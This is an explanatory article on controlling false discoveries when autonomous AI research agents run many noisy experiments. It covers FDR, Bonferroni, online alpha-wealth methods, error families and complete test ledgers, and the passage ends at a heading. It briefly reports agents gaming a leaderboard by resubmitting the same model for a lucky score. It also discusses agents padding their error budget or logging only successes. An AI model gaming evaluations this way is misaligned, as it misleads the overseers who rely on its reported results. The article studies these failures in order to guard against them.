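# Controlling false discoveries across an autonomous agent's lifetime of experiments

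## Why an agent that keeps testing accepts false findings

An autonomous research agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to decide what to try next. Many such agents work on machine learning, where an experiment means training or prompting a model and measuring its score. These scores are noisy; for example, training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. An agent that tries enough changes will therefore find some that look like improvements only because of chance.

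Statisticians call the general problem multiple testing and have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly for human scientists with a fixed list of questions. An agent has no such list, and nobody knows beforehand how many tests it will make. It may run for days or weeks, and it starts using each accepted finding immediately.

### What research agents do now

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program with a simple design that others have since copied. According to VentureBeat, the agent edits a script that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes and measures the validation loss, which is the model's error on text outside its training data. The agent keeps the change if the loss went down and reverts it otherwise. One overnight run completed 126 experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that a two-day run completed 700 and found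 20 changes that together made a larger model train 11% faster.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has run similar loops on safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator. The scores went onto a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, while the study's human researchers were paid $150 an hour. In an earlier Anthropic study,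 nine agents did a combined 800 hours of research for about $18,000.

Several AI systems have produced biomedical findings that experiments then confirmed, but each laboratory test is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A false lead in a laboratory therefore wastes more than the half hour it wastes on a GPU, but an agent working on a GPU has far more chances to pick one up because tests there are faster.

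A lucky score becomes a lasting problem through promotion, the pipeline's decision to accept a finding or change and build later work on it. In *AutoScientists*, a Harvard system (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), nine agents in the standard set-up share one current best program, called the champion. Every new experiment applies its change to the champion's code. When a change wins, it becomes part of the new champion, and some of the agents go on to propose variants of it. Because scores are noisy, if an improvement falls within the measured noise, the agents must confirm it on a second random seed before promotion. Without such a check, a useless change stays in the code and attracts follow-up experiments, and the next real improvement has to beat its lucky score.

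### What a single test establishes

A statistical test is an attempt to reject the null hypothesis, which is the claim that there is no effect or no improvement. For an edit to a training script, the null hypothesis is usually that the edit does not lower the loss. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

*Regimes* (2026), a report on a self-improving question-answering system, describes a change that raised accuracy by one percentage point on the evaluation set, the held-out data on which the system's loop tests candidate changes. The outcome flipped on 13 questions, seven for the better and six for the worse. If the change had no effect, each flip was equally likely to go either way, and seven or more of the 13 would be improvements exactly half the time. The p-value is therefore 0.5, which is very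 weak evidence that the change helped. The loop promoted it anyway because its default rule accepted any gain above zero. On the same split of the data, one of the promotions had shown a gain of nine points, yet the system ended the run only one point better than it began.

A stricter pipeline compares the p-value with a test level, a threshold such as 0.05. If the p-value is at or below the level, the pipeline rejects the null hypothesis and counts a discovery. If the null hypothesis was true, the discovery is false. The level limits the chance of a false discovery only when the p-value is valid. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, give the standard condition for validity, which is that when the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below any level x with probability at most x. When there is no effect, a valid test at level 0.05 therefore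 reports one at most one time in 20. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, and it grows with the amount of data and the size of the effect.

The rule "keep it if the score went up" also has an error rate, even though nobody set it deliberately. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged code on a language-model training benchmark, that a check with one random seed would accept about one in seven useless changes even with a minimum gain required, which corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.14.

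### How often a discovery is false

At a significance level of 0.05, a test of a hypothesis with no real effect behind it has at most a 5% chance of producing a false discovery. This does not mean that only 5% of discoveries will be false, because that share depends just as much on how many of the tested hypotheses are true.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers 1,000 tests at level 0.05 with power 0.8. If 100 of the tested effects are real, the tests detect 80 of them. Of the other 900 tests, 5%, or 45, come out positive by chance, so 45 of the 125 discoveries (36%) are false. If only 10 effects are real, the tests detect 8, and about 50 of the other 990 come out positive by chance, so about 86% of the discoveries are false. The level and power are the same in both cases, but the share of false discoveries is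 higher in the second because fewer of the tested effects are real.

(Colquhoun called this share the false discovery rate. In a 2015 reply to a comment on the paper he conceded that the term might have been a mistake, because researchers on multiple testing use the same name in a different context. Their usage comes below, and it is the one that matters for an agent's error budget.)

A general formula appears in Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Write R for the number of real effects among the tested ideas divided by the number of ideas with no effect. Then

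share of discoveries that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + test level).

A discovery is more likely true than false only if power × R exceeds the test level. By the same formula, limiting false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries at power 0.8 requires a test level of about 0.005 when one idea in ten is good, and about 0.0004 when one in a hundred is. Nobody running an agent knows R, and it may well fall during a run as the agent uses up the obvious improvements. Ioannidis concluded that in human science, the more relationships a field tests and the less it selects them beforehand, the less likely its findings are to be true. An agent that can try an idea for a few dollars has little reason to select ideas before testing them.

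When no real improvement is available, every discovery is false, whatever the level. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a situation close to this. Small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters repeatedly revised their own prompts and kept any revision that scored higher on the same 40 problems. With no large gain available, they kept 13 to 21 spurious changes per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted changes brought no improvement, and the most fragile model ended 4.9 points worse than it started. The models are tiny by current standards and 120 problems give only a rough measure, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the same problem can happen to any agent that accepts every gain on a noisy score.

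If all 700 changes in the autoresearch run had been useless, testing them at a level of 0.05 would still have produced about 35 apparent improvements. The agent found only 20, so the count alone is not evidence that any of the changes helped. Better evidence is that the changes still helped on a larger model, but that result supports them as a group, and a few of them could still be useless.

Selecting results that pass a threshold also inflates the measured effect size, since lucky results pass more often. In Colquhoun's simulations with a true effect of 1.0, the measured effect averaged 1.14 among experiments that reached significance. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that the winning score on their leaderboard is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

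### Correcting for many tests

The older way to limit false discoveries is to control the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of making at least one false discovery in a set of tests. If all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, m tests at level 0.05 without correction produce at least one false discovery with probability 1 − 0.95^m. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) reports that this probability is more than 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100.

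Several of the m tests can be of the same idea. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, 26 involved an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score. In its reasoning, one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the flagged methods reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

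Bonferroni's correction controls the FWER at 0.05 by running each of m tests at level 0.05/m. The m error probabilities then add up to at most 0.05, however the tests depend on one another. The stricter threshold reduces power. For the 700 experiments of the two-day run, each test would need a p-value of about 0.00007 or lower.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target. They argued that a screening programme should limit the proportion of its leads that are false, because a few false leads among many good ones do little harm. They defined the false discovery rate (FDR) as the expected share of discoveries that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no discoveries. (The marginal FDR, or mFDR, is a close relative: the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries.) If every null hypothesis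 is true, any discovery makes the share 100%, so the FDR equals the FWER. An agent that controls the FDR at 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of promoting anything when there is nothing to find. When some effects are real, the FDR is never larger than the FWER and is usually smaller, so a rule that controls only the FDR can be less strict.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
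2. Give the p-value of rank i the threshold 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject that null hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their own thresholds.

This example uses five experiments with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04 and 0.30. The last column shows the thresholds after adding a sixth experiment to the batch.

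| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni level, five tests | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, five tests | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.05 |

Bonferroni keeps one discovery, the experiment at 0.001. Benjamini-Hochberg starts with the largest p-value, 0.30, which fails because it is above its threshold of 0.05. The next, 0.04, equals its threshold and passes, so the procedure keeps that experiment and the three with smaller p-values. The thresholds rest on a rough estimate of the share of discoveries that are false. With a cut-off of 0.04 and five tests, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, which is 5% of the four kept. Benjamini and Hochberg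 proved that for independent tests the procedure holds the FDR at or below the chosen level.

The choice of correction can change which findings a trial supports. "Controlling the False Discovery Rate" reanalysed a trial of two heart attack treatments, whose original report had drawn conclusions from 15 outcomes without any correction. The Bonferroni correction supported three of the differences between the treatments. The paper's own procedure also supported a fourth, the reduction in deaths, which had a p-value of 0.0095.

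### Why a running agent cannot use a batch method

Benjamini-Hochberg is a batch (or offline) method, which means it requires all the p-values, and their number, before any decision can be made. Suppose the agent applied it after five experiments and promoted four changes, then ran a sixth experiment with a p-value of 0.90. The thresholds shrink, as the last column of the table shows. The fourth change's p-value of 0.04 is now above its threshold of 0.0333, and the largest rank that passes is the third. The agent would have to withdraw the fourth discovery, although it has learned nothing new about that change. If four more experiments then had p-values of 0.0001, the change would count as a discovery again, with rank 8 of 10 and a threshold of exactly 0.04.

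Unlike a journal editor with a finished study, an agent constantly faces this problem, because by the sixth experiment the agent has already trained new models on top of the fourth change.

The obvious workarounds are poor. If the agent waits until the end of the run to promote anything, no experiment can build on an earlier one. If it reruns Benjamini-Hochberg after every test but never withdraws a promotion, the changes in its code are no longer the set that the procedure returned, which is the only set the proof covers. If it splits the run into 20 batches of independent tests and corrects each batch separately at 5%, then when there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false discovery is back at 64%. Since every discovery would be false, the FDR for the whole run is also 64%.

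The agent needs an online procedure, which decides each test as it arrives, without knowing later results or how many tests will follow. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) describes the setting as an infinite stream of hypotheses, with a new set of discoveries usually reported at every step. The guarantee on false discoveries therefore has to hold throughout the run.

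Bonferroni has a simple online version, which fixes a sequence of test levels that add up to 0.05, such as 0.025, then 0.0125, and so on by halves. It keeps the FWER at or below 0.05 without knowing how many tests will follow, and earlier decisions never change. But the tenth test already needs a p-value of about 0.00005 or lower. A sequence that shrinks more slowly only delays the problem, since any levels with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, and, as Robertson and colleagues note, the chance of detecting a real effect shrinks with them. In 2008, the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed treating the permitted error as a balance, called alpha-wealth, that each test reduces and each discovery increases, so that an agent that keeps making discoveries can keep testing.

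## Choosing the error rate and the set of tests it covers

Before any procedure can set a test level, a pipeline's designer has to decide which kind of error to limit and over which tests to count it. Both decisions can change what counts as a discovery. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that opened in 2005, had reported on seven treatments by 2018. *Online error control for platform trials* (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2022) applied several rules to the trial's p-values at a level of 0.025. Three treatments passed without any correction, and two passed under Benjamini-Hochberg. Only one passed under Bonferroni when the level was divided by 20, the number of treatments that the trial might eventually test. Adding the drug docetaxel to standard care had a p-value of 0.006, so it passed under Benjamini-Hochberg but would have passed under Bonferroni only in a set of four tests or fewer.

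### What each error rate limits

V is the number of false discoveries an agent has made so far, and R is its total number of discoveries. The false share is V / max(R, 1), which is zero when there are no discoveries. P is a probability, and E is an average over imagined repeats of the same run. The definitions below follow Robertson and colleagues.

| Error rate | Definition | Guarantee at 5% | What it still allows |
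|---|---|---|---|
| Per-test | P(a given true null hypothesis is rejected) | Each useless change has at most a 5% chance of passing | About 50 false discoveries in 1,000 useless changes |
| FWER | P(V ≥ 1) | At most a 5% chance of any false discovery | Any number of false discoveries in the unlucky 5% of runs |
| FDR | E[V / max(R, 1)] | The false share averages at most 5% | Single runs with a much higher false share |
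| mFDR | E[V] / E[max(R, 1)] | Expected false discoveries are at most 5% of expected discoveries, counting an empty run as one | Short runs full of false discoveries, if long runs offset them |
| False discovery exceedance (FDX), limit 10% | P(the false share ever reaches 10%) | At most a 5% chance that this happens | A false share just under 10% in every run |

The FDR and the mFDR can differ widely, even though they look almost the same. Suppose half of an agent's runs end with one discovery, which is false, and the other half end with 99 discoveries, all real. The FDR is the average share of discoveries that are false, which is 50%. The mFDR is the expected number of false discoveries (0.5) divided by the expected number of discoveries (50), which is only 1%. Someone who looks at a single run would care about the FDR, while someone who pools the output of many runs would care about the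 mFDR.

Robertson and colleagues treat the FDR as the default and the mFDR as a practical substitute where nobody has proved FDR control. The two are very close in some simulations, but not in general. The mFDR has an advantage for an agent that stops once it has found enough, because several of the main online procedures control it even when the stopping time depends on the results. The same procedures are guaranteed to control the FDR only at times fixed beforehand.

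False discovery exceedance addresses a different weakness of the FDR, which is an average and so allows some runs to have a large share of false discoveries. With the FDR at 5%, the chance that at least half of the discoveries are false at a given time can be as high as 10%, since the average is still 5% if a tenth of runs are at 50% false and the rest at zero. Robertson and colleagues recommend controlling the exceedance when the number of tests is modest or the tests are strongly correlated, because the false share then varies most around its average. The guarantee is hard to meet early in a run, because a false first discovery makes the false share 100%, so the first discovery has to be almost certainly real. The earliest online method for the exceedance had no more power than online Bonferroni. A later one, supLORD, has more power and lets the user start the guarantee only after a chosen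 number of discoveries.

### Matching the rate to the use of a finding

For a lead that takes little compute to follow up, such as a change to a training script that the agent will try again anyway, the FDR is usually the right choice. One false lead among 20 wastes a few GPU-hours, and avoiding that waste with a stricter rule would mean discarding many good leads. Per-test control can even be enough if every lead must pass a fresh test before anything depends on it.

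FDR control is not enough for a published claim, because the guarantee covers the whole collection of discoveries and may not hold for a few selected from it. Suppose an agent has made 100 discoveries, five of them false, and writes up the five most surprising. All five could be false. It is safer to control the FWER over all the tests from which the agent selected the claim.

For a change to a deployed system, the FWER is again the natural starting point, since one bad change can reach every user. It becomes impractical for a system that takes hundreds of changes a year, and the exceedance is then a reasonable compromise. (When the system is modifying itself, the designer can also limit the error of each decision separately from that of the whole run.)

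Whether the tests need correction also depends on the rule for promoting a change. Suppose a change must beat the old version on accuracy and also pass tests of speed and safety. Each test can run at 0.05 without correction, because a change that fails one requirement can be promoted only if it passes that test by luck. If improving on any one of three benchmarks is enough, a useless change has three chances to pass by luck, and the error rate rises to about 14% if the tests are independent. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) uses the same figure for three tests of one joint claim.

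### Which tests belong together

Every error rate except the per-test rate is defined over a set of tests, which statisticians call a family. For an agent, the family could be all the tests of one question, all the tests on one dataset, everything in one project, or everything the agent ever tests. Experts disagree about how to choose the family and whether to define one at all.

In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine adjustment. In his view, adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever a study observes, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He also argued that stricter thresholds hide real effects and that scientists should be free to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong. In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*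 (2014), he conceded that adjustment would make sense for studies of random numbers, and perhaps of psychic phenomena, but found it much harder to defend for studies of drugs, where real effects are common.

By this standard, many research agents need to adjust for multiple comparisons. In the PACE experiments, most of the changes that the models accepted brought no improvement, so testing them was close to studying random numbers. Rothman's argument is stronger early in a project, when good ideas are plentiful.

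Mark Rubin of Durham University objects on logical grounds. If a researcher runs 20 tests at 0.05 and makes a separate claim about each hypothesis, the chance of wrongly rejecting any particular true null hypothesis is still 5%. The researcher needs to correct for the 64% chance of at least one error only when making the joint claim that at least one of the 20 effects is real. Otherwise, Rubin (2021) argues, researchers need not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking". In his view, the same reasoning applies to millions of tests on the same data.

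The disagreement is sharpest when a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the one that succeeded. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) contrasts Rubin's view of this case with that of the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. Mayo holds that the real procedure was to search 20 tests for a significant result, which has an error rate of up to 64%. Rubin argues that the researcher reported a claim about one hypothesis, and that its error rate is 5% whatever else went unreported, but accepts that hiding the failures can bias the broader conclusions people draw.

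The statistician Jelle Goeman (2022), in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"*, replied that Rubin had mistaken a common example of the FWER for its definition. Textbooks often illustrate the FWER with a case with no real effects, such as 20 colours of jelly bean that do not cause acne. But the FWER is the probability of making any false claim, whichever effects are real. If two of the colours do cause acne, uncorrected testing still produces a false claim 60% of the time. Goeman also pointed out that, under Rubin's position, a researcher with two uncorrected results could claim that teal and mauve beans each cause acne, but could not claim that at least one colour does, even though the second claim follows from the first.

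Andrew Frane argues that Bonferroni's correction supports a statement about each hypothesis, because its guarantee holds even when some of the effects are real. Frane is replying to the complaint that a correction supports only a vague joint claim, as if a doctor ordered 20 laboratory tests and learned only that some were abnormal, which would be true of a single overall test.

Rubin (2026) is right that running more tests does not make a valid p-value less valid, but the owner of a pipeline wants to know how many of the promoted findings are false, which depends on the whole collection. Rubin explicitly leaves false discovery rates out of the argument, so accepting it in full is no reason to reject an FDR budget. Both camps would also require a correction when an agent tries 40 versions of one idea and claims the idea works because one version passed.

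Goeman accepts that a paper can defensibly leave its results uncorrected if it presents all of them side by side with equal emphasis. An agent never does this, since it builds on the successful results and drops the rest. This suggests that a family should contain all the tests from which the agent picks results to act on or report.

### Lessons from platform trials

Medical researchers have faced a similar choice with platform trials such as STAMPEDE, which test many treatments under one protocol, usually against a shared control group, and can keep adding new treatments. *The use of complex clinical trials* (Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the advice that European regulators gave on 29 trials with several treatments or diseases. Eleven of the trials set no maximum number of treatments or patient groups, much like an agent with no planned end.

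Opponents of adjustment point out that nobody would correct for multiple testing if the same treatments were tested in separate trials. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* attributes this argument to Hughes and the opposite view to Bender and Lange, who consider control of the FWER mandatory for the main hypotheses of a confirmatory experiment. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* reports that the statisticians of ACTIV, an American programme of COVID-19 treatment trials, chose not to adjust for testing several drugs at once, partly because regulators decide on each drug independently. Nguyen and colleagues found that European regulators generally accepted uncorrected tests in exploratory trials and where groups of patients could count as independent. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise does not generally recommend a correction for different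 drugs, but calls for one when a trial tests several doses or formulations of the same drug.

The chance of at least one false success is still large. It reached 40% in simulations by Robertson, Wason and colleagues that tested 20 ineffective treatments at 2.5% each.

The distinction between related and unrelated treatments is also hard to apply. Lee, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, had two reviewers judge how closely the treatments in each of 97 British trials were related. The reviewers disagreed or were unsure about 37 of them. Only 33 of the 90 trials with results to analyse corrected for multiple treatments. Corrections were no more common in trials of closely related treatments than in trials of distinct ones, although the numbers were small.

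The argument for treating each drug separately applies poorly to an agent. A regulator can approve one drug without relying on the result for another, but an agent adds each accepted change to the program on which it tests the next. The shared control group is a closer parallel, because an agent compares changes with its current best program. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* explains that sharing a control group makes the results positively correlated. This lowers the chance of making at least one error compared with separate trials, but errors tend to occur together. If the current best program's measured score happens to be too low, every change tested against that score looks better than it is.

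### Is a lifetime a meaningful set?

No journal requires scientists to correct a result for everything they have tested in their careers, so a lifetime error budget for an agent can seem strange. It also has two practical drawbacks. First, years of failed tests in chemistry could leave almost none of the budget for testing a promising idea in chip design, though some versions of the FDR give old tests less weight over time. Second, true discoveries in one project can make room for too many false ones in another. If an agent makes 95 easy and certain discoveries in one project and five false ones in another, its lifetime false share is 5%, even though everything it found in the second project is wrong. An agent could even make this room deliberately by testing things it already knows to be true.

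Small families are too lenient if the agent can declare a new question whenever its error budget runs low, because its false discoveries then have no effective limit. People may also resist large families. Robertson and colleagues expect companies sponsoring a shared trial, or product teams in one firm, to object if other groups' results make their own tests stricter.

For most pipelines, a sensible default is to treat each project as one family, which includes all the tests whose winners enter the same code or body of findings. A family for each dataset makes more sense when many projects share the data, and a lifetime budget when one owner must answer for everything an agent promotes. The designer should fix the family's boundary before the run starts and prevent the agent from changing it. Choosing one family does not always rule out a guarantee over another. For example, Robertson and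 colleagues describe methods that test hypotheses in batches and control the FDR both within each batch and over the whole sequence.

### What it costs to split a budget

Dividing a run among sub-agents has the same effect as correcting each batch of tests separately, and makes it easy to create many error budgets without noticing. If 1,000 sub-agents each control the FDR at 5% and no effect is real, up to about 50 of them can be expected to report at least one false discovery.

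The definition of the mFDR also shows what happens when some effects are real. For account number k, control at level α means that

E[V_k] ≤ α × E[max(R_k, 1)] ≤ α × (E[R_k] + 1).

Adding up K accounts gives

E[V] ≤ α × (E[R] + K).

The term α × E[R] grows with the number of discoveries, as the designer intended. The other term, α × K, comes from the extra 1 in each account, so every new account adds 0.05 to the permitted number of false discoveries, even if it produces no discoveries. The next table gives the largest expected number of false discoveries that this inequality allows at α = 0.05, with the ratio of that number to all expected discoveries in brackets.

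| Expected discoveries in total | One shared account | 1,000 separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 550 (5.5%) |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 55 (55%) |

These are upper limits, and a real system may do better. They show that splitting does little harm when each sub-agent has plenty to find, but serious harm when most have nothing to find. The extra 1 makes a real difference only in accounts that end with no discoveries.

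One remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the 1,000 sub-agents, so that each receives 0.00005, but this reduces the power of their tests. For example, suppose a one-sided test with normally distributed noise has an 80% chance of detecting some effect at a level of 0.05. At 0.00005 the chance falls to about 8%, and restoring it takes roughly 3.6 times as much data. Software can instead track one shared total for all the sub-agents, which wastes less because those with nothing to test leave their share to the others.

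### Using probabilities instead of error rates

A Bayesian pipeline estimates the probability that each finding is false, given its data. This estimate depends on a prior, the probability assigned to a real effect before the test. Suppose the data are 20 times as likely if a change works as if it does not. The probability that the change works is then about 95% if half of such ideas work, 69% if one in ten works, and 17% if one in a hundred works.

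The local false discovery rate applies this calculation to a large set of tests:

local FDR(z) = π₀ × f₀(z) / f(z),

where z is the measured result, π₀ is the share of tested ideas with no effect, f₀(z) is how often such ideas produce a result near z, and f(z) is how often all tested ideas do. If the model is right and the promoted findings have local FDRs that average 5%, then 5% of them can be expected to be false, however many other tests the agent ran.

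Robertson and colleagues describe an online method of this kind by Gang, Sun and Wang, in which a convincing discovery adds to the alpha-wealth and a doubtful one reduces it. The method can detect substantially more real effects than rules based on p-values, but it controls the FDR only approximately in the long run, and only if its Bayesian model fits the data.

Hierarchical models are an alternative to both full adjustment and none. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2022), in a review of Rubin's 2021 paper, agreed with Rubin but regretted that the paper did not discuss them. Such a model estimates how much real effects vary across all the tests and pulls each noisy result towards the average. If the true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, a measured gain of 2 points becomes an estimated gain of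 0.4. This corrects the inflated scores of results that came out on top partly by luck, which setting a test level does not do.

Estimating the prior still requires choosing a family of earlier tests. A prior learned from easy early improvements will be too high once the agent has used them up, and one learned in another field may not apply. An error rate based on valid p-values doesn't require estimating a prior, which is a good reason to prefer it when the agent has little history.

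### What a false finding costs

An error rate counts a useless line of code and a change that disables a safety check as one false discovery each. It also counts a false finding from the first hour of a run the same as one from the last, although hundreds of later experiments may depend on the early one. It does not count missed improvements. Rothman called it "absurd" to trade false discoveries against missed ones without estimating how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

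A simple decision rule can include these costs. Let q be the probability that a finding is false, B the benefit of promoting it if it is real, and C the cost of promoting it if it is false. Promotion is worthwhile on average when (1 − q) × B exceeds q × C, or equivalently when

q < B / (B + C).

If the harm from promoting a false finding equals the benefit from promoting a real one, the pipeline should promote any finding that is more likely real than not. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, q, the probability that the finding is false, must be below 5%. If it is 999 times the benefit, q must be below 0.1%. For this rule, q must be a posterior probability, not a p-value.

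Designers who prefer error rates can use separate error budgets for low-risk and dangerous changes, or a version of the FDR in which some false discoveries count more than others. Robertson and colleagues list such penalty weights among the extensions of a leading online procedure. A false change to a safety check might count as much as 50 false changes to a learning rate, but the designer has to choose that number.

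## Recording every test, including the failures

A family is only useful if someone knows which tests are in it. A folder of accepted changes does not show whether the agent tried 30 or 3,000 ideas to get them. A pipeline therefore needs a test ledger, a complete record of the tests run, including failed and abandoned ones. Human scientists have mostly worked without one, and several studies have measured the damage.

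### The file drawer problem

In 1959, the statistician Theodore Sterling reported that 286 of the 294 articles using significance tests in four psychology journals (97%) had rejected the null hypothesis. Sterling saw that this could happen even if many of the effects were not real. If 20 researchers test for the same nonexistent effect, about one of them will get a p-value below 0.05 by chance. If only that researcher publishes, readers have no reason to doubt the result.

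Rosenthal (1979) named the problem in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. In the extreme case, journals contain the 5% of studies that are false discoveries, and the other 95% sit in laboratory file drawers.

Nobody could count the studies in the drawers, so Rosenthal asked how many there would have to be to overturn a published finding. Statisticians call the answer the fail-safe N. Its derivation takes three steps:

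1. Express each of the k published results as a Z-score, the measured effect divided by its standard error. If there is no effect, a Z-score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Add up the Z-scores and divide by √k. If there is no effect, this combined score also has a standard deviation of 1, so it is significant at a one-sided level of 0.05 when it exceeds 1.645.
3. Add N hidden studies whose Z-scores average zero. The sum stays the same, but the divisor grows to √(k + N). The finding stops being significant once the combined score falls to 1.645.

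Solving for N gives

N = (sum of the Z-scores)² / 2.706 − k,

where 2.706 is the square of 1.645. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to be a problem if N exceeded 5k + 10, according to Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*.

Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, applied the fail-safe N formula to Rosenthal's own extreme case. Out of 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, researchers publish the 50 with p-values below 0.05. The Z-scores of these 50 average 2.06 and sum to about 103, which gives a fail-safe N of roughly 3,900, far above the 260 that the rule of thumb requires. The finding therefore looks very safe, although it is false and only 950 studies are unpublished.

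The mistake is in the third step, which assumes that the hidden studies average zero. With no real effect, all 1,000 studies together average zero, so if the published ones average well above zero, the rest must average slightly below it, in this case about −0.11. Over 950 studies, that is enough to cancel the published sum. A formula by Iyengar and Greenhouse allows for the negative average and gives the number of hidden studies needed as about 570, well below the 950 that are hidden. Fragkos and colleagues add that hidden studies may also show a small real effect, in which case the fail-safe N can be too low.

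Even so, the formula gave many researchers confidence. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (2008) reports that Rosenthal and Donald Rubin dismissed the file drawer as a threat to research on interpersonal expectations because it would have had to hold over 65,000 studies. Researchers still use the method. *Bacterial N2O mitigation potential in soil-based systems and liquid cultures*, a meta-analysis of ways to reduce nitrous oxide emissions, relies on the 5k + 10 rule to rule out publication bias.

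Scargle concluded that combined results are trustworthy only if the analyst is certain that they include every study carried out, and that a survey of published literature can almost never provide this certainty. An automated pipeline can provide it because its own software launches the experiments.

### Where null results disappear

TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists, keeps an archive of all the studies it has funded. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used it to follow experiments that never reached a journal. They started with 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searched for papers on each one and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none. They established the outcome of 221 and sorted them by how the original researchers described the results. About 41% had strong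 results, 37% mixed and 22% null.

Roughly 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with half of those with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results. This gap arose mainly before papers reached journals, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed explanations from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought such a result had no chance of publication, and nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

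TESS experiments had passed peer review and had enough participants to detect the effects being studied, so poor quality does not explain the missing results. The results were lost when researchers decided whether their experiments were worth recording. A script that tests a change every five minutes and reverts the failures without logging them loses results in the same way.

Registered Reports remove that decision. A journal reviews the question, design and analysis plan before anyone collects data, and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Publication bias may not explain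 the whole gap, because more than half of the Registered Reports were replications, and researchers may prefer to replicate findings they already doubt. But even among the Registered Reports that tested original ideas, only half had positive results.

### How missing failures defeat a correction

Suppose an agent tests 200 useless ideas. About 10 of them will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If the agent records only those 10, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction has no effect and accepts all 10 false discoveries. The threshold for the largest of the 10 p-values is 0.05 × 10/10 = 0.05, and it is certain to pass because the agent recorded only p-values below 0.05.

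With all 200 tests in the record, the tenth-smallest p-value is still about 0.05, but its threshold is now 0.05 × 10/200 = 0.0025. The smallest p-value is typically about 0.005, twenty times its threshold of 0.00025. If the tests are independent, the procedure accepts nothing in 95% of such runs.

The Bonferroni correction also fails. Applied to the 10 recorded tests, it sets a level of 0.005 for each test, and the chance of accepting at least one of them is about 65% instead of the 5% the designer wanted.

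Leaving some of the failures out of the record weakens control of false discoveries, though less than leaving out all of them. If half of the tests are missing and all of the missing ones were clear failures, every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is twice as high as it should be, as if the designer had chosen an FDR of 10% instead of 5%.

An online procedure is just as vulnerable. Under the version of Bonferroni that halves the significance level after each test, an agent that records only its successes keeps testing at 0.025 until something passes, because its failures aren't counted. With 200 useless ideas, the chance of at least one false discovery is over 99%.

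### What counts as a test

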